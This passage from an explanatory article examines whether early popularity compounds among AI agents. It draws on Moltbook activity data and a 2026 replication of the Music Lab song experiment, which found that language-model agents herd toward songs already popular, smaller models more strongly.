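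The early accounts had more time to collect upvotes, though, and the researchers did not correct for this. A ten-day-old account would have ten times as many upvotes as an equally popular one-day-old account. Early users may also have been more skilled, received more promotion from the site or faced less competition. Price and colleagues therefore say only that the pattern is consistent with popularity attracting popularity.

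Most accounts weren't active long enough to build a lead. For half of them, the first and last observed actions were less than two and a half minutes apart. The agents also did not seem to learn much from success. Li and colleagues found that an agent's later posts were no more similar to its popular earlier posts than to its unpopular ones.

All these figures are harder to interpret because human operators choose each agent's model, instructions and posting schedule, and one person can run many accounts. Goyal and colleagues cite research that found only a minority of Moltbook's active agents were truly autonomous, but they could not identify those agents in their own data. Holtz found that 34% of messages were exact copies of others and that seven templates, two of which advertised a cryptocurrency, produced 16% of all messages. Much of the inequality on Moltbook may therefore be between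 people with different scripts rather than agents with different abilities.

Better data would record when each upvote arrived and who operated each account. The clearest test would be to give a few upvotes to randomly chosen new accounts and see whether they later attracted more attention than the rest. Choosing them at random would remove differences in skill, arrival time and promotion. Experiments with human users have shown that a single arbitrary positive rating can lead others to rate the same item more highly.

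### Songs that become popular by chance

Researchers can also separate luck from quality by running the same contest several times. The best-known example is Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs. Only some of them could see how often others had downloaded each song. Seeing the download counts made the songs' success more unequal and harder to predict.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the experiment with 13 language models and new AI-generated songs. Each agent saw 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and recommended the ones it liked. For each model, one group of 1,440 agents chose without knowing what the others had done. Eight groups of 720 saw how many recommendations each song already had. Another eight groups of 720 also saw the titles listed in order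 of popularity. The groups had no contact with each other, so the same song's success could vary between them.

Early choices had a large effect. When the song titles were listed in order of popularity, the choices of a group's first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to agents who chose independently did. This held for all 13 models, and for 12 of them when the agents saw only the counts. On average, seeing only the counts moved the models' choices away from independent judgement about nine times as far as it had moved people's. The comparison is rough because people heard the music, whereas the models only read the lyrics.

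More capable models were less easily influenced. GPT-5 departed from independent judgement about as much as people did when the songs were ranked by popularity, while Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, departed more than eight times as far. If agents chose suppliers in the same way, an early leader would benefit most in a market where customers used cheap models.

This is stronger evidence of cumulative advantage than the Moltbook data, because the songs and procedures were the same in every group. But unlike songs, agents that are ahead could use their success to improve, and agents that are behind could cut their prices or copy their rivals. Leads among agents might therefore grow faster or disappear sooner.

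How a marketplace displays its agents would also matter. In 12 of the 13 models, choices moved further from independent judgement when songs were listed by popularity than when they appeared in random order with popularity counts beside the titles. An operator could therefore weaken an early leader's advantage by shuffling the list or hiding the counts.
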